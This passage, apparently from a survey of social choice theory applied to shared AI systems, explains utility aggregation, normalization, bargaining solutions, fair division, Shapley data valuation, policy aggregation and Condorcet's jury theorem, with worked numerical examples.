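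Both papers analyse what raters could gain by lying, but neither tests whether raters try to. A paid rater who is one of thousands and may never use the model has little reason to lie. The risk is greater when a developer invites the public to take part, because an organized group can then recruit members and tell them all how to answer.

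## Adding up utilities and comparing them between people

Even when everyone reports honestly, a ranking leaves out how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose the 100 people get the following amounts of welfare, or *utilities*, from the assistant's three possible responses to moral questions:

| Number of people | Verdict (A) | Main views (B) | Decline (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
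| 35 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 25 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Everyone ranks the responses as before, so B is still the Condorcet and Borda winner. But A has the highest total, 400 against 185 for B and 155 for C, because its 40 supporters gain so much from it.

These totals make sense only if one person's unit of utility is worth the same as another's. If we aren't sure of that, we might rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. The 40 then get 1 from A, 0.1 from B and 0 from C, while everyone else gets 1 from their first choice, 2/3 from their second and 0 from their third. B now wins with 52.3, against 51.7 for C and 40 for A. The group therefore has to decide how to compare people's utilities before adding them up.

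### Which comparisons a rule needs

In 1970 Sen found a precise way to state which comparisons a rule relies on. We list the changes to people's utilities that would make no real difference, just as switching from centimetres to inches doesn't change a length, and require the rule to give the same ranking before and after any of them.

If we can't compare utilities between people at all, we may stretch and shift each person's utilities separately, and Arrow's theorem still applies. Suppose one of the 40 has utilities of 10 for A and 1 for B. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, only those two numbers matter when we rank A against B. By stretching and shifting, we can turn them into any other pair in which A is higher, such as 1 and 0.99. We then know only that this person prefers A, which was already in their ranking.

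Each kind of comparison makes different rules available:

| What we can compare | Changes that make no difference | Rules available | Choice here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | Stretch and shift each person's utilities separately | None that meets Arrow's conditions | – |
| Levels (who is better off) | Apply one order-preserving change to everyone's utilities | Maximin, leximin | B |
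| Differences (who gains more) | Stretch everyone's utilities equally, shift each person's separately | Utilitarian sum | A |
| Ratios within each person's utilities, from a fixed zero | Stretch each person's utilities separately, without shifting | Nash product | B |

*Maximin* ranks alternatives by the utility of the worst-off person, which is 1 under B and 0 under A or C. *Leximin* does the same but breaks ties by the utility of the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The *Nash product*, best known as a solution to bargaining problems, multiplies everyone's utilities together. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every alternative, so the ranking stays the same.

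Maximin and the utilitarian sum depend on different facts. Suppose the 60 people who rank A last are better off than we thought, and we add 5 to all their utilities. Every total rises by 300, so the sum still picks A. But maximin switches from B to A, because the worst-off people now get 5 under A and only 1 under B. If we instead replace every 10 in the original table with 3.5, the order of the numbers doesn't change, so maximin still picks B. But the sum switches to B, because A's total falls to 140.

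The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an even rougher comparison is enough to avoid Arrow's result. If we know only who is above and below a shared threshold, such as a poverty line, a rule can count the people below it.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Harsanyi argued that a group that makes sensible choices under risk has to add utilities. He measured utilities by people's preferences among *lotteries*, which give each alternative some probability. For example, each of the 40 would be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C, so B lies a tenth of the way from C to A on their scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed this method in the 1940s, and economists call the results von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities.

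In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi made three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that the person ranks lotteries by their average utility.
- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

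He proved that the group must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's VNM utilities.

The proof starts with two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The value the group places on a lottery therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between any two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two would give them, and the group's value is the average of its values for the two. The group's value must therefore be a function that turns averages into averages, and only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, perhaps plus a constant, does this. These assumptions still allow zero or negative weights. Later versions of the theorem make every weight positive by strengthening the third assumption: if everyone finds one lottery at least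 as good as another, so does the group, and if somebody also strictly prefers it, the group does too.

Other rules can lead a group to prefer an option that every member likes less. Suppose option X gives Hana 1 unit of utility and Ivo nothing, Y gives Ivo 1 and Hana nothing, and Z gives each of them 0.4. Under maximin, X and Y have a value of 0 and Z has a value of 0.4, so a group that follows expected utility theory will prefer Z to a coin toss between X and Y. Yet the toss gives Hana and Ivo an expected utility of 0.5 each, so both prefer it to Z. The Nash product has the same problem.

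The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Adding the utilities in the 100-person table as they stand gives A the higher total, but dividing each person's utilities by their range before adding gives B the higher total. Both methods are weighted sums, so Harsanyi's assumptions don't determine which one to use.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Sen also objected that VNM utilities may not measure welfare, and Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, developed the objection. Suppose that Hana's welfare would be 0, 25 or 100 in three outcomes, and that she is so cautious that she is indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Her VNM utilities are then 0, 5 and 10, the square roots of her welfare. A utilitarian wants to add up welfare itself, but if everyone is like Hana, Harsanyi's formula adds up the square roots, which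 gives extra weight to gains for people with little welfare.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the word "welfare" never had such a precise meaning. She compares it to the phrase "twice as big", which for a cubic package could mean twice the width, surface area or volume. Earlier utilitarians could say which of two lives was better for someone, but they may have had no settled way to say how much better. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning, and Sen's question of whether VNM utility "really" is welfare has no definite answer.

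Sen thought introspection was enough to tell people about differences in their welfare, regardless of how they gamble. This seems plausible in Hana's case, since she could sensibly say that going from 25 to 100 would improve her life more than going from 0 to 25, and that she simply dislikes risk. If such judgments are meaningful, Harsanyi's theorem needs a further argument before it supports utilitarianism. Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum of welfare.

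### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second assumption in 1967. Suppose Hana and Ivo both need a treatment, but there is only enough for one of them, and each would gain 1 unit from it. With equal weights, treating Hana is exactly as good as treating Ivo. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than choosing Hana. But the toss seems fairer, because it gives Ivo a chance.

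The philosopher John Broome replied that we should count unfairness as part of the outcome. Ivo is worse off if someone passes him over than if he loses a fair draw, so the toss does have a higher total. This saves the theorem, but if we may build any feature of the procedure into the outcome, the axioms rule out very little.

Another reply is that Diamond's view seems to recommend tossing the coin for ever. If a toss is better than choosing Hana, then once the coin lands in her favour, it is better to toss again than to treat her. Diamond's defenders can answer that Ivo has already had his fair chance. That seems right, but it means the group also evaluates the history of a choice, which is close to Broome's view.

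Other critics reject the stronger third assumption. A coin toss between X and Y will leave either Hana or Ivo with nothing, so a group that values equality may prefer Z even though both of them prefer the toss. People may also agree on a lottery only because they disagree about the facts, just as Hana and Ivo might both welcome a bet because each is sure of winning. Greaves cites Mongin and d'Aspremont, who argue that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs don't.

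### Comparing one person's gains with another's

In 1938 the economist Lionel Robbins retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but he didn't think any observation could prove him wrong. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical assumption, not a scientific finding. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, notes that Arrow, who had also rejected such comparisons, had accepted by 1978 that comparing people's levels of utility might be possible.

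Harsanyi thought that we make such comparisons by extended sympathy. We imagine having another person's tastes as well as their circumstances, and ask whether we would rather be Hana under B or Ivo under A. He also imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group. In the 100-person example, this observer would expect 4 units from A and 1.85 from B, and so would choose A. The philosopher John Rawls later argued that people who didn't know their own position would follow a maximin rule. Under that rule, they would choose B here.

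*Fair Utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi's approach requires different observers to have the same preferences about being one person rather than another, and many critics doubt that they do. Harsanyi argued that people's tastes have causes, such as biology and upbringing, and that observers who understood those causes would agree. But two observers could understand why Hana loves risk and Ivo hates it, and still disagree about whose life they would rather have.

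Some comparisons are better supported because everyone can see the evidence. Hardly anyone doubts that a painkiller does more for someone with a broken leg than for someone with a slight headache. We judge this from their injuries, their behaviour and what each would give up for relief. A sceptic who objects that the person with the headache may be suffering more inside would, by the same reasoning, have to deny that we can know anything about other people's feelings.

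For finer comparisons, Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses a unit from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This unit is common to everyone only if a barely noticeable improvement is worth the same to each person. If Hana can distinguish 40 steps between her worst and best outcomes and Ivo only ten, her interests count for four times as much.

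Rough comparisons can still be useful for choosing a voting rule. Lehtinen argues that researchers can test every rule on the same assumed utilities, so that the comparison doesn't favour any of them. Under all the common rules he simulated, strategic voting led to the alternative with the highest total utility more often than honest voting did. Broadly acceptable candidates attracted more strategic votes than candidates with passionate supporters and many opponents. The assumed utilities still matter, because rules that respond to strength of preference will look better if that strength is assumed to vary widely between people.

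### Putting everyone on one scale

When evidence isn't enough to compare people's utilities, a group can use *normalization*, which rescales each person's utilities by a common standard before adding them. The best-known version, *relative utilitarianism*, sets each person's worst alternative to 0 and their best to 1, as in the second calculation for the 100 people.

In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens showed that this is the only rule for lotteries that satisfies their weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Their main change was to let the collective ranking of x and y depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other. They argued that this requires giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, because we can measure how strongly someone prefers x to y only by comparing both with other alternatives. For instance, we needed C to measure how much the 40 prefer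 A to B.

*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* derives the same rule from how a planner would trade one person's chances against another's. Suppose the planner can raise Hana's chance of getting her favourite alternative instead of her least favourite by one percentage point, but only by lowering Ivo's. Under relative utilitarianism, the planner should do this if Ivo's chance falls by no more than one point. This treats Hana and Ivo equally in one sense, but it gives her as much weight as him even if she finds all the alternatives nearly equally good and his least favourite would ruin him.

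The paper *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalizing the *variance* of people's utilities instead, which measures how widely they are spread around their average. In practice, this means dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The two methods can pick different winners:

| | x | y | z | w |
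|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana's utility | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ivo's utility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1 | **1.1** | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal variances | **2.38** | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

Hana and Ivo already have the same range, so the first method doesn't change their utilities, and y wins. But half of Ivo's utilities are at the top of his range and half are at the bottom, so his standard deviation is 0.5, while Hana's is about 0.42. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation therefore raises Hana's more than Ivo's, and x wins.

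The paper's case for variance rests on the principle that everyone should have an equal say. Someone who gave every alternative the same utility would have no influence on which alternative has the highest total, so the paper measures people's influence by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. For a list of n utilities, the straight-line distance to the nearest list of equal numbers is √n times the standard deviation, so people whose utilities have equal variance have equal influence by this measure. The paper is mainly about how to weigh rival moral theories, but the same mathematics applies to people.

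Both methods depend on which alternatives are on the list. If somebody adds an exact copy of x, the standard deviations change and equalizing variance now picks y, by 2.25 to 2.11. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares normalizations partly by whether such clones affect them. Clones don't affect equalizing ranges, but somebody can manipulate that method by adding an extreme option. Suppose the developer adds a response D, which nobody wants, to the original 100-person table. Its utility is −27 for the 60 opponents of A and 0 for the other 40. The opponents' ranges grow from 3 to 30, so their objections to A count a tenth as much, and A beats B by 94 to 63.

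A group can reduce this problem by fixing each person's scale once, over a broad set of possible decisions. This also lets some decisions matter more to a person than others. If the group instead rescales for every choice between two alternatives, each person's preferred alternative gets 1 and the other gets 0. Adding these numbers is the same as majority voting, so majority cycles can return. A broad scale avoids this, but someone has to decide which decisions to include and how much weight to give each.

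Sen argued in 1970 that setting the utility of everyone's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1 is no fairer than other normalizations, such as setting the worst to 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1. The second normalization would pick x for Hana and Ivo. However, it gives some people more influence than others. With four alternatives, someone who loves one and gives the rest 0 can put it 1 unit ahead of the others, while someone who hates one and likes the rest equally can put it only 1/3 of a unit behind. So we have reasons to reject some normalizations.

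Those reasons support different methods depending on how we measure distance from indifference. If we use the largest gap instead of straight-line distance, equal say requires equal ranges. If we add up all the gaps, it requires a third method, based on average distances from the median. People's preferences don't determine which of these distances matters, so choosing one is an ethical decision about what equal treatment means.

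Normalization is easier to defend as a fair compromise than as a measure of welfare. It keeps a "utility monster", someone with enormously strong preferences, from deciding every outcome. But it would be odd to conclude that everyone is equally well off when they get their favourite option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one person who is happy with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar.

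### The total or the worst off

Suppose we can compare both levels and differences of utility between people. Suppose also that a rule meets Arrow's conditions with a slightly stronger Pareto condition, treats people alike, ignores anyone who is indifferent between all the alternatives, and does not always give the best-off person their way. In 1978, Deschamps and Gevers proved that such a rule must be either leximin or one that ranks alternatives by total utility, except perhaps when totals are tied.

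*Prioritarians* want something in between. Like Brighouse and Fleurbaey, they add up a function of welfare that favours people who have less. If that function is the square root, B beats A in the 100-person example by about 133 to 126. But if we add 10 to everyone's utilities, A wins by about 369 to 344, while the rankings by leximin and by the sum stay the same. Prioritarians therefore need to know what counts as zero welfare, which the theorem doesn't assume.

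An assistant can also combine responses by giving each one some of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximizing the total while limiting the harm to any person or group. In the 100-person example, we could require that everyone gets at least 1 unit on average. The best combination then lies between those chosen by the plain sum and by maximin:

| Rule | Share of A, B, C | Each of the 40 | Each of the other 60 | Total |
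|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10 | 0 | 400 |
| Sum with a minimum of 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 6.2 | 1 | 308 |
| Maximin | 17%, 42%, 42% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 208 |

The weakness of adding up utilities is that small gains to many people can outweigh a terrible harm to one. If a change gives a million users 0.001 units each, the total gain of 1,000 units outweighs a loss of 900 units to one person. Maximin has the opposite fault. It rules out any gain to the other 99 people, however large, if it requires even the slightest loss to the worst-off person. In the table, moving from the minimum of 1 to full maximin takes about 4.1 units from each of the 40 and gives each of the others about 1.1.

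A minimum seems the most sensible of the three for a shared assistant, although it violates Harsanyi's second assumption because the group prefers the combination to each of A, B and C alone, much as Diamond preferred the coin toss to choosing either patient. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify using weighted sums, so their harm limits need a separate defence. Setting the minimum also requires comparing levels of welfare, but recognizing when someone is badly harmed is much easier than measuring everyone's gains.

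## Bargaining and dividing shared resources

Bargaining theory starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Nobody has to accept less than that, so the parties have to settle only how to share the gains from agreeing.

Suppose two groups share 20 hours of computing on an AI system. The first gains 1 unit of welfare per hour. The second gains 0.5 units for each of its first 12 hours and nothing after that, so it can gain at most 6. Without an agreement, neither group may use the system, and both get 0.

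| Rule | What it does | Hours | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Maximizes the total gain | 20 and 0 | 20 and 0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gives each group the same fraction of the most it could gain | 12.5 and 7.5 | 12.5 and 3.75 |
| Nash | Maximizes the product of the gains | 10 and 10 | 10 and 5 |
| Leximin | Maximizes the smaller gain, then the larger | 8 and 12 | 8 and 6 |

The sum gives every hour to the first group, because each hour is worth twice as much there.

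### The axioms behind each solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the product rule. If party *i* gets utility u_i from an agreement and d_i without one, the rule maximizes

(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2)

among the agreements that leave nobody below d_i. At 10 hours each, moving an hour raises one group's gain by 10% and lowers the other's by 10%. From any less equal split, moving an hour to the group with fewer hours would raise its gain by a larger percentage than the other group lost.

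Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived this rule from four conditions:

- *Pareto optimality*. No other agreement is better for one party without being worse for another.
- *Symmetry*. If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Scale invariance*. Measuring one party's utility in different units doesn't change the agreement.
- *Contraction independence*. If some agreements become impossible but the chosen one doesn't, the parties keep it.

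The example can be used to follow the proof. Scale invariance lets us count the first group's gains in units of 10 and the second's in units of 5. The Nash solution is then (1, 1), and no agreement gives the groups more than 2 in total. If the second group could use all 20 hours, the groups would be interchangeable, so (1, 1) would be the solution by symmetry and Pareto optimality. The second group's actual limit of 12 hours rules out some agreements but not (1, 1), so by contraction independence, it remains the solution.

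The limit on what the second group can use therefore doesn't change the Nash solution. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that a party not lose when new agreements become possible and the most the other party could gain stays the same (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*).

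The Nash solution can violate individual monotonicity. Suppose the second group learns to make better use of its first 3 hours, which now give it 1.5 units each, while the next 9 give 1/6 each. Its maximum gain is still 6 units, but it now gains more from any allocation of fewer than 12 hours. The Nash solution now gives it 3 hours and 4.5 units, down from 5 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises its gain from 3.75 units to about 4.7. For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies individual monotonicity and Nash's other three conditions.

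The *egalitarian* solution maximizes the smallest gain, u_i − d_i. Dividing all 20 hours to equalize gains would require a gain of 6⅔ for each group, but the second group can gain at most 6. The rule therefore gives each group a gain of 6 and leaves 2 hours unused. Leximin gives those hours to the first group.

Kıbrıs shows that the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies symmetry and three other conditions. First, no other possible agreement can be better for everyone. Second, adding a constant to all of one party's utilities, including its utility without agreement, must not affect the gains. Third, nobody may lose when new agreements become possible. Because leximin uses the idle hours, it violates the third condition. If the second group became able to use all 20 hours, leximin would give each group 6⅔, down from 8 for the first group.

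### When one side has a better fallback

Now suppose the first group has an older system that would give it 6 units if the talks failed, but that it wouldn't need if they succeeded. Or suppose instead that the second group has one that would give it 2. The table shows each group's final utility:

| Rule | Neither has a fallback | First group has 6 | Second group has 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 20 and 0 | 20 and 0 | 20 and 0 |
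| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.5 and 3.75 | 13.5 and 3.2 | 10.7 and 4.7 |
| Nash | 10 and 5 | 13 and 3.5 | 8 and 6 |
| Leximin on gains | 8 and 6 | 10.7 and 4.7 | 8 and 6 |

The sum ignores the disagreement point, so in the last column the second group would refuse its proposal. The other rules generally favour whichever group has the better fallback. (Leximin can't help the second group in the last column, because that group already has all the hours it can use.)

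Critics object that these rules reward prior advantage. The first group gets 13 shared hours instead of 10 under the Nash solution only because it already owned something else. The rules can also reward threats. If the first group can credibly threaten to disable the second group's older system, the disagreement point changes from (0, 2) to (0, 0), and the Nash solution changes from (8, 6) to (10, 5). The first group gains 2 units without carrying out the threat. Nash's 1950 model excludes such cases by assuming that neither party can affect the other's welfare without its consent. John Rawls argued that giving people shares according to their power to threaten isn't a conception of justice.

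A person who is less cautious about risk can also get a larger share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two people divide a pie. One is neutral about risk and the other is cautious, with utility equal to the square root of their share. The Nash solution gives the risk-neutral person two thirds of the pie, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives them 62%. Kıbrıs points out that people can therefore gain by acting less cautious than they are.

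Defenders reply that bargaining solutions can secure everyone's consent without anyone comparing the groups' utilities. If we double all the second group's utilities in the original example, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions divide the hours as before, but leximin would cut that group from 12 hours to 10 because its gains now look larger.

This is a good reply when the parties could walk away, as two companies pooling their hardware could. It is much weaker when the fallback is unfair, because people who accept a deal to avoid something worse haven't endorsed the worse thing. The developer of a shared AI system usually decides what happens if users don't agree, and so can choose a fair fallback. If the fallback is 10 hours each, worth 10 and 5 units, no other division helps one group without hurting the other, so all three bargaining rules keep the equal split.

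### Dividing things that nobody owns yet

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects, and each starts with what he already owns. The theory of *fair division* usually considers things that nobody owns yet. It has two classic standards:

- A division among n people is *proportional* if each person gets at least 1/n of what everything is worth to them.
- It is *envy-free* if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own.

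When people value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, an envy-free division that gives out all the items is also proportional. Each person values their own share at least as much as any of the n shares, so they value it at no less than the average, which is 1/n of the total.

Indivisible items can make both standards impossible to meet. If two people want one painting, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. A weaker standard, *envy-freeness up to one item* (EF1), allows Hana to envy Ivo only if removing a single item from his bundle would end her envy. Taking turns to pick items achieves this, but people may end up with bundles they would all gain by trading.

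Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, proved that maximizing the product of people's utilities gives a division that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. To see why it is EF1, suppose Ivo values his own bundle at 4 and Hana's at 10, and would still envy her if she lost any one item. Suppose also that he values at 3 the item in Hana's bundle with the lowest ratio of her value to his. That item is 3/10 of the bundle's value to him, so it is at most 3/10 of the bundle's value to her. If she gives it to him, his utility rises from 4 to 7 and hers falls by at most 30%. The product is then at least 7/4 × 7/10 = 1.225 times as large, so the original division didn't maximize it. The same calculation works whenever one person would still envy another after any one item was removed from the other's bundle.

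The researchers used the product rule on Spliddit, a free website where people divide 1,000 points among the items to show how much they want each. A user dividing an inheritance with three brothers had tested the old method on three people and five equally valuable items, and asked why it gave one person three items and the others one each. The product rule gives two, two and one, because 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1.

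Caragiannis and colleagues also checked 1,281 real divisions from the site against a third standard, the *maximin share*, which is the most a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the items into one bundle per person and choosing last. The product rule would have given everyone at least their maximin share in more than 95% of cases, and no one would have got less than three quarters of theirs in the rest. Finding the division that maximizes the product is NP-hard, but their program handled 50 people and 150 items in under 30 seconds.

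The guarantee depends on each person valuing a set of items at the sum of the items' separate values. If people want items mainly in combination, such as a left and a right shoe, there may be no division that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. Limits on who may receive what also weaken the guarantee. In *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah prove only half of the EF1 guarantee for a broad class of such limits. People may also gain by misreporting their values. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues showed that the product rule with a fixed way of breaking ties prevents this, even for groups, if each person either wants or doesn't want each item.

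### Sharing processors and memory

Computing jobs need resources in combination, usually in roughly fixed proportions. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues designed a rule for this case in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011). A user's *dominant resource* is the one they use the largest share of, and the rule equalizes users' shares of their dominant resources as far as possible.

Ghodsi and colleagues give an example with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Hana's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of Ivo's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Hana's dominant resource is memory and Ivo's is processors. The rule lets Hana run 3 tasks and Ivo 2, so each gets two thirds of their dominant resource (12 of the 18 GB for Hana and 6 of the 9 processors for Ivo). With the whole system to themselves, Hana could run 4.5 tasks and Ivo 3, so each also gets two thirds of their maximum number of tasks,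 which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

The product rule would use the machines more fully, letting Hana run about 4.1 tasks and Ivo about 1.6. But if Ivo claimed that each of his tasks needed 2 GB instead of 1, he could run 1.8. Under dominant resource fairness, nobody can gain by lying about what their tasks need. People do lie about this. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so some users ran pointless loops to qualify.

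Language models are harder to share fairly because two users with the same share may get very different service. *Equinox* (2025) argues that no single measure, such as the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed, is enough, so it keeps separate counts for fairness to users and efficient use of the hardware. *eFAIR* (2026) similarly argues that equal shares of resources can produce unequal progress.

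### Sharing what people produce together

A group sometimes has to divide something its members created. Suppose three people contribute data for training a model. Any pair that includes the first contributor produces a model worth 60, all three together produce one worth 90, and any other combination is worth nothing.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, imagines the contributors joining one at a time. Each gets the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order. With n contributors, if v(S) is what a set S can produce, contributor *i* gets

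the sum, over every set S that excludes *i*, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ].

| Order of joining | First adds | Second adds | Third adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **20** | **20** |

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same share. Anyone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. If the group works on two projects, each person's share of the combined value is the sum of their shares from each project.

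The last condition lets us break the problem into simpler ones. The model's value equals 60 for having contributors 1 and 2, plus 60 for having 1 and 3, minus 30 for having all three. The other conditions require each part to be split equally among the contributors it depends on. The first contributor therefore gets 30 + 30 − 10 = 50, and each of the others gets 30 − 10 = 20. Any such problem can be broken down this way, so only one rule satisfies all the conditions.

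In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed using the Shapley value to measure how much each piece of training data contributes to a model's performance. Developers can use the results to find mislabelled data or decide how to pay contributors. Calculating the values exactly requires training a model on every subset of the data, which means more than a million models for 20 contributors. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which the data could be added.

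Shapley values can mislead people who use them to choose data. Suppose Hana and Ivo hold identical data, either copy of which is worth 60, and Gita's data always adds 20. The Shapley values are 30, 30 and 20. A developer who can afford only two datasets and buys the two with the highest values gets 60, although one copy plus Gita's data would give 80. Ivo can also cheat by submitting his data under two names. Each of the three copies then has a value of 20, so his payment rises from 30 to 40.

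The values also depend on how the developer measures performance. If the test questions are all in English, excellent data in Welsh may seem worthless. Even with a good test, the Shapley value measures only what data adds, not the effort or expense of providing it or what the contributors need. The first of the three contributors gets 50 because the other two can't produce anything without that person's data. This advantage is much like having a strong fallback in bargaining.

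### One AI system with several people's goals

An AI system that acts for several people has to divide its effort among their goals. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) model this as a set of situations, actions that lead from one situation to another, and a separate reward function for each person. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The obvious method, choosing the policy that maximizes the sum of the reward functions, can give a different result if one person's rewards are doubled. This is a problem if the system infers people's rewards from their behaviour, because it can't distinguish one reward function from another that is twice as large.

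They therefore use rankings. No one could rank every policy separately, so they represent each policy as a point that records how often it leads to each action in each situation. These points form a solid shape, and a policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies the person likes no better than that one. A policy's Borda count becomes the sum of these fractions across people. Another rule, which we can call max-quantile, picks the policy whose lowest fraction is highest. In the computing example, it would give each group 10 hours, since each likes that at least as well as half of the possible splits.

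Alamdari and colleagues proved that there is always some policy that everyone likes at least as well as at least 1/e (about 37%) of the possible policies. The policy at the centre of mass of the shape formed by all possible policies has this property, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. An algorithm that can estimate volumes can efficiently find the max-quantile policy, which makes the lowest such fraction across people as high as possible. But finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is NP-hard, even approximately.

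They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, with rewards on different scales. After rescaling each person's results to run from 0 to 1, they measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well:

| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean of results |
|---|---|---|
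| Utilitarian sum | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The sum gave almost no weight to one person. But the comparison assumes that the differences in scale are meaningless. If an accident at one warehouse really would hurt its owner ten times as much, the inspector should probably spend more time there. Rules based on rankings can't take the size of the harm into account.

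Measuring volume also brings back the problem of clones. Suppose one person wants response A, another wants B, and max-quantile chooses each half the time. If the developer lists two wordings of A as separate actions, more of the possible policies favour A, and the rule chooses A about 71% of the time.

Later researchers have chosen various rules. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of averages with a parameter p that a developer must choose. The family gives the ordinary average when p is 1, the same ranking as the Nash product when p is 0, and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity.

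*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses the lottery over candidate statements that maximizes the product of people's expected utilities. With the utilities from our earlier example of 100 people, this lottery would select a verdict (A) 35% of the time, the main views (B) 49% and declining (C) 16%, while maximizing their sum would always select A.

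*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) instead applies the product to each person's share of the decision, so everyone controls an equal share of the probability and assigns it to their favourites. For the 100 people, this is the same as random dictatorship, which seems a worse way to run a shared assistant because it ignores B's broad appeal.

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) presents an AI system that proposes divisions the parties may reject and aims for the Nash solution. Such a system needs information about what each party would get without an agreement. If the parties supply that information themselves, they have good reason to exaggerate. In the computing example, the first group could raise its share from 10 hours to 13 by falsely claiming a fallback worth 6.

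## Combining judgments of fact, and keeping them apart from values

In the computing example, whether the first group has a fallback worth 6 units is a question of fact. Splitting the difference between the two groups' claims would be a poor way to answer it, because the aim is to get the number right.

Rules for combining values usually give people an equal say, but a rule for combining judgments of fact should give more weight to people who are more often right. Suppose Eve answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, Finn and Gita do so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among the three is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better asking Eve alone. If a group knows each person's accuracy p, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)). This gives Eve 5.4 times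 the weight of Finn, so she outweighs five people like him. Her accuracy on factual questions would not justify giving her extra votes on what the assistant should value.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Often nobody knows who is more reliable. Condorcet's theorem covers the simplest case, in which a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It makes two assumptions:

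- *Competence*. Everyone has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half whichever answer is correct.
- *Independence*. Given which answer is correct, one person's vote tells us nothing about how anyone else votes.

By the theorem, the majority in a group with an odd number of members (three or more) is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With three voters and p = 0.6, the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648.

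| Voters | p = 0.6 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
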